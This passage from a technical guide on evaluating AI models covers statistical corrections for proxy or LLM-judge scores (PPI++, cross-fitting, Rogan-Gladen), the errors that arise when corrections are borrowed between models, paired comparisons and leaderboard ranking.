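| Model B | 0.06 | 19 | 37 |
| gpt-4.1 on GPQA | 0.02 | 50 | 100 |

*Cross-fitting* means splitting the gold sample in two, calculating the weight on one half and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. It needs more labels to match the precision of the gold-only estimate, but it avoids a flaw in the standard interval formula, which treats the weight as if the evaluator had known it in advance. As a result of that flaw, the PPI++ interval is always narrower than the gold-only interval, even when the PPI++ estimate is less precise.

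Mani and colleagues tested PPI++ with and without cross-fitting on protein data with a correlation of 0.81. With 20 labels, the usual PPI++ interval, which doesn't use cross-fitting, contained the true value only 87 percent of the time, less often than the gold-only interval. Cross-fitting corrected most of this shortfall. The usual version still tended to have the smaller error, so its main problem was overconfident intervals.

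PPI++ can also fail when the proxy gives nearly every case the same verdict. In *Regression for the Mean*, Eyre and Madras (2024) estimated how often various language models refuse a request, using 1,000 unlabelled responses and small gold samples. Compared with the gold labels alone, PPI++ reduced the error by about 30 percent for one model but increased it by up to 20 percent for another, for which the proxy's verdicts varied half as much. The weight PPI++ gives the proxy is a covariance divided by the proxy's variance, so a small variance magnifies any error in the covariance.

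If a very consistent model passes the threshold on 95 percent of cases, a gold sample of 20 contains one dropped case on average, and none about 36 percent of the time. The evaluator would then be setting the weight from one dropped case or none.

Eyre and Madras suggest shrinking the weight by adding a constant to the variance in its denominator. With this change, the error for the second model was about 10 percent lower than with gold labels alone. The benefit was largest with around 20 labels and faded as the sample grew. Arawjo also shrinks the weight, and his software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, a cutoff that is partly a judgment call. Both he and Bowyer and colleagues warn against bootstrap intervals for small samples, based on their own simulations.

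Some evaluators buy labels in rounds and stop when the interval is narrow enough. Ordinary intervals are unreliable under this rule because the evaluator is more likely to stop when chance has made the interval too narrow. *CELEUS* (2026) uses intervals designed for repeated checking. In experiments that stopped at a width of 0.05, these intervals missed the true value less than 5 percent of the time. The experiments do not show that the intervals are valid at every round.

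### Using Model A's correction for Model B

An evaluator who has paid for 200 labels may want to use the same correction for the next model. Suppose they apply Model A's sensitivity of 0.756 and specificity of 0.671 to Model B's proxy score of 0.80. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives

(0.80 + 0.671 − 1)/0.427 = 1.10

An accuracy estimate of 110 percent is impossible, and Model B's true accuracy is 0.62. Model B repeats its wrong answers much more consistently than Model A does, so its specificity is only 0.326. With this specificity and Model B's sensitivity of 0.877, the formula gives the correct accuracy.

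Fiedler derives the size of this error. If a model has true accuracy a, the bias from borrowed rates is

[a × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − a) × (difference in specificity)] / J

where each difference is the model's own rate minus the borrowed one, and J is Youden's J for the borrowed rates. For Model B, this is (0.62 × 0.121 + 0.38 × 0.345)/0.427 = 0.48. Without the division by J, the error would be 0.21.

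Other corrections also fail, though less severely, when the evaluator takes them from a different model. Subtracting Model A's bias of −0.035 from Model B's proxy score gives 0.835. Applying Model A's band accuracies to Model B's bands gives 0.716, which is still almost 10 points too high. These errors are harder to notice because both estimates fall between 0 and 1.

PPI++ does not avoid this problem. Fiedler shows that if an evaluator reuses one model's labels for another and assumes equal error rates, PPI++ is unbiased only with a weight of 1/J, which makes it the same as the Rogan-Gladen formula.

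### Fiedler's test of shared corrections

Fiedler studied how borrowed corrections affect comparisons between two models. He began with simulations in which one model was 5 points more accurate than the other and, for each model, the judge's sensitivity equaled its specificity. In one set, he varied the judge's J for the first model and kept J 0.05 higher for the second. This small difference made the shared Rogan-Gladen intervals miss the true gap too often even at moderate values of J, and they missed it more often as J fell.

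In the other set, J was 0.3 for the first model and up to 0.3 higher for the second. The shared correction became more biased as this difference grew. At the largest difference, the corrected comparison was more biased than the uncorrected one, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. Giving each model its own Rogan-Gladen correction removed much of the bias but produced very wide intervals. PPI++ with separate labels for each model kept coverage close to 95 percent at every difference.

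He then compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on four subjects from MMLU-Pro. A judge read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions was the gold sample. The shared correction used gold labels for Qwen only, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma a new one. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, divided between the two models.

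The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Subject | True difference | Uncorrected | Shared Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) |
| Mathematics | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) |
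| Law | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 (−0.071 to +0.374) | +0.011 (−0.077 to +0.103) |
| Engineering | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 (+0.122 to +0.319) | +0.044 (−0.049 to +0.133) |

In biology, Gemma was almost 5 points more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge passed 99 percent of Qwen's right answers and only 75 percent of Gemma's. The correction applied Qwen's rate to Gemma, so it treated many of Gemma's right answers as wrong. It estimated Gemma's accuracy at 0.244, but it was actually 0.766.

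Giving each model its own Rogan-Gladen correction, with twice as many labels, produced an estimate of −0.002 and an interval from −0.635 to +0.528. An interval this wide avoids a confident mistake but doesn't help choose between the models.

PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead by 10 points, and its interval just missed the true value. With twice as many labels, it estimated the lead at +0.142, with an interval from +0.090 to +0.195. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the estimates were +0.137 and +0.133. The gold labels were the same for both judges, and PPI++ relies mostly on those labels when the judge is poor, so one likely cause of the overestimate is that the gold sample happened to contain questions that favoured Gemma.

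In law, the uncorrected comparison was almost exactly right, but only because the judge overestimated both models by similar amounts. With the second judge, the uncorrected difference was −0.040.

### Checking whether a correction transfers

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference in J between the models and a confidence interval for that difference. The biology results were a clear warning sign, because J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference excluded zero.

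In mathematics, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero, so there was no sign that a shared correction would fail. Yet the shared correction produced a significant difference between two models that were practically equal. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction.

Small gold samples weaken the check. Models A and B have J values of 0.43 and 0.20. With 200 labels for each model and independent errors, the interval for the difference would typically run from about 0.05 to 0.40, which excludes zero. With 50 labels each, it would run from about −0.13 to 0.58, which includes zero, so the evaluator might conclude that sharing was safe.

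Two models can have the same J but different error rates. If a new model's sensitivity is 10 points higher than Model A's and its specificity is 10 points lower, J is the same for both. Correcting the new model's estimate with Model A's rates would then overstate its accuracy by 0.10/0.427, or 23 points. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is safer than comparing J alone.

The check also cancels much of the saving, because the evaluator needs gold verdicts for both models to decide whether one set would have been enough. A shared correction might still be worthwhile for an independent judge that has given stable results across many models, but probably not for a proxy based on each model's own consistency.

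### When new gold labels are needed

Labels that record the correct answer to each case can be reused to correct the estimate for any model. If the experts instead judged a model's free-text responses, their labels apply only to those responses, so correcting the estimate for a new model requires new labels.

For labels that record correct answers, the common changes have these consequences:

| Change | What the evaluator should do |
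|---|---|
| New model version | Run it on the gold cases and recalculate the correction |
| Further training | Do the same, but replace any gold cases that were in the training data |
| New threshold, temperature or number of samples | Recalculate the correction, with fresh labels if the old ones helped choose the setting |
| New mix of cases | Label a random sample from the new population |
| Revised medical guidelines | Relabel the affected cases |

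A provider may update a commercial model without changing its name, so the evaluator should record the exact version and occasionally rerun the gold cases.

A new mix of cases is the hardest change to handle with few new labels. If a hospital starts to see more low-agreement cases but accuracy within each band stays the same, it is enough to update the share of cases in each band. If accuracy within the bands changes too, the old labels give a wrong estimate. For example, if Model A's accuracy in the high band falls from 80 to 70 percent, the old band accuracies overstate its total accuracy by 6 points. Fifty new labels in that band would measure its accuracy there to within about 13 points, so a check of that size could easily miss the 10-point fall.

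Reusing a gold sample to choose between models can also make the chosen model's score too high. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally accurate versions of Model A on the same 200 labels and releases the one with the highest score. If the versions made independent errors, the released version's score would be about 6 points too high on average. Similar versions share many errors, which reduces the effect, but the developer should still measure the final version on fresh labels.

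### Ranking models

Uncorrected scores can rank models wrongly even when the proxy is usually right. Dorner and colleagues show that a proxy with 90 percent accuracy can be biased by 10 points in either direction, so it could reverse the order of two models whose accuracies differ by almost 20 points. Random errors are much less harmful. In one of their experiments, a simulated answer key with random errors on 40 percent of MMLU questions preserved the ranking of the models almost perfectly.

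A judge can also score well on standard measures of agreement with human raters and still lead researchers to false findings. Arawjo simulated researchers running significance tests directly on a judge's scores. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement counted as "almost perfect".

The best way to compare two models is to test both on the same cases and analyse the difference in their scores on each case. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies PPI++ to these differences. The share of labels saved is again a squared correlation, between the difference in gold scores and the difference in proxy scores. A proxy that measures each model's accuracy well may therefore be little help in comparing them.

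Gao and colleagues tested this on six machine-translation datasets with 11 to 17 systems each. Using different cases for the two systems raised the variance in at least 92 percent of the corrected comparisons, by an average of 11 to 167 percent depending on the dataset. They also found that the usual significance test for corrected differences can report too many false differences when there are few labels. As an alternative, they propose a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences to see how large a gap chance could produce. This test is more reliable in small samples but less likely to detect a real difference, and it assumes the differences are distributed symmetrically.

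Even a paired test needs many labels to detect a small difference in accuracy between two models. Models A and B differ by 1.5 percentage points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, an evaluator needs about 9,800 labeled cases that both models have answered for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If their errors are independent, the evaluator needs about 16,300.

To estimate the difference in accuracy between two models, the evaluator needs to label only the cases where their answers differ. When the answers match, both models are right or both are wrong, so the case adds nothing to the difference. If Models A and B give different answers on 35 percent of these 9,800 cases, the evaluator needs about 3,400 labels. Estimating either model's accuracy still requires labels on cases where they agree.

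With more than two models, choosing a separate PPI++ weight for each pair gives the most precise comparisons. But Dorner and colleagues point out that the results may not form a consistent ranking, since the first model could beat the second, the second could beat the third, and the third could beat the first. Using one accuracy estimate per model avoids this but makes the comparisons somewhat less precise.

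Public leaderboards have the same difficulty separating similar models. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines the mathematics leaderboard of the voting site Arena in October 2026. The top model's plausible ranks ran from 1 to 29, and the top five models had an average of 27 plausible ranks each.

Such sites can use their votes more efficiently by asking for more comparisons between closely ranked models. This is called *adaptive* collection because earlier votes influence which pairs come next. A simple analysis would then give too much influence to the pairs compared most often. Sargent and colleagues correct for this by weighting each vote by one over the probability that the site would choose that pair. A vote on a pair with a 5 percent chance counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair with a 50 percent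 chance. They add a judge's predictions with a separate weight for each pair, so the predictions have little influence on pairs where the judge is unreliable.

The method gives each model a range of ranks. In large samples, all the ranges contain their models' true ranks at once with the stated confidence. In experiments with real prompts and responses, the ranges were narrower than those from human votes alone. In fully simulated experiments, a good judge let the site request fewer expensive comparisons and cut evaluation costs by up to 53 percent without losing precision.

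The site still has to collect some human votes on every pair. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of choosing a pair falls towards zero, the estimate of its win rate cannot improve at the usual rate as votes accumulate, unless the judge predicts human votes perfectly.
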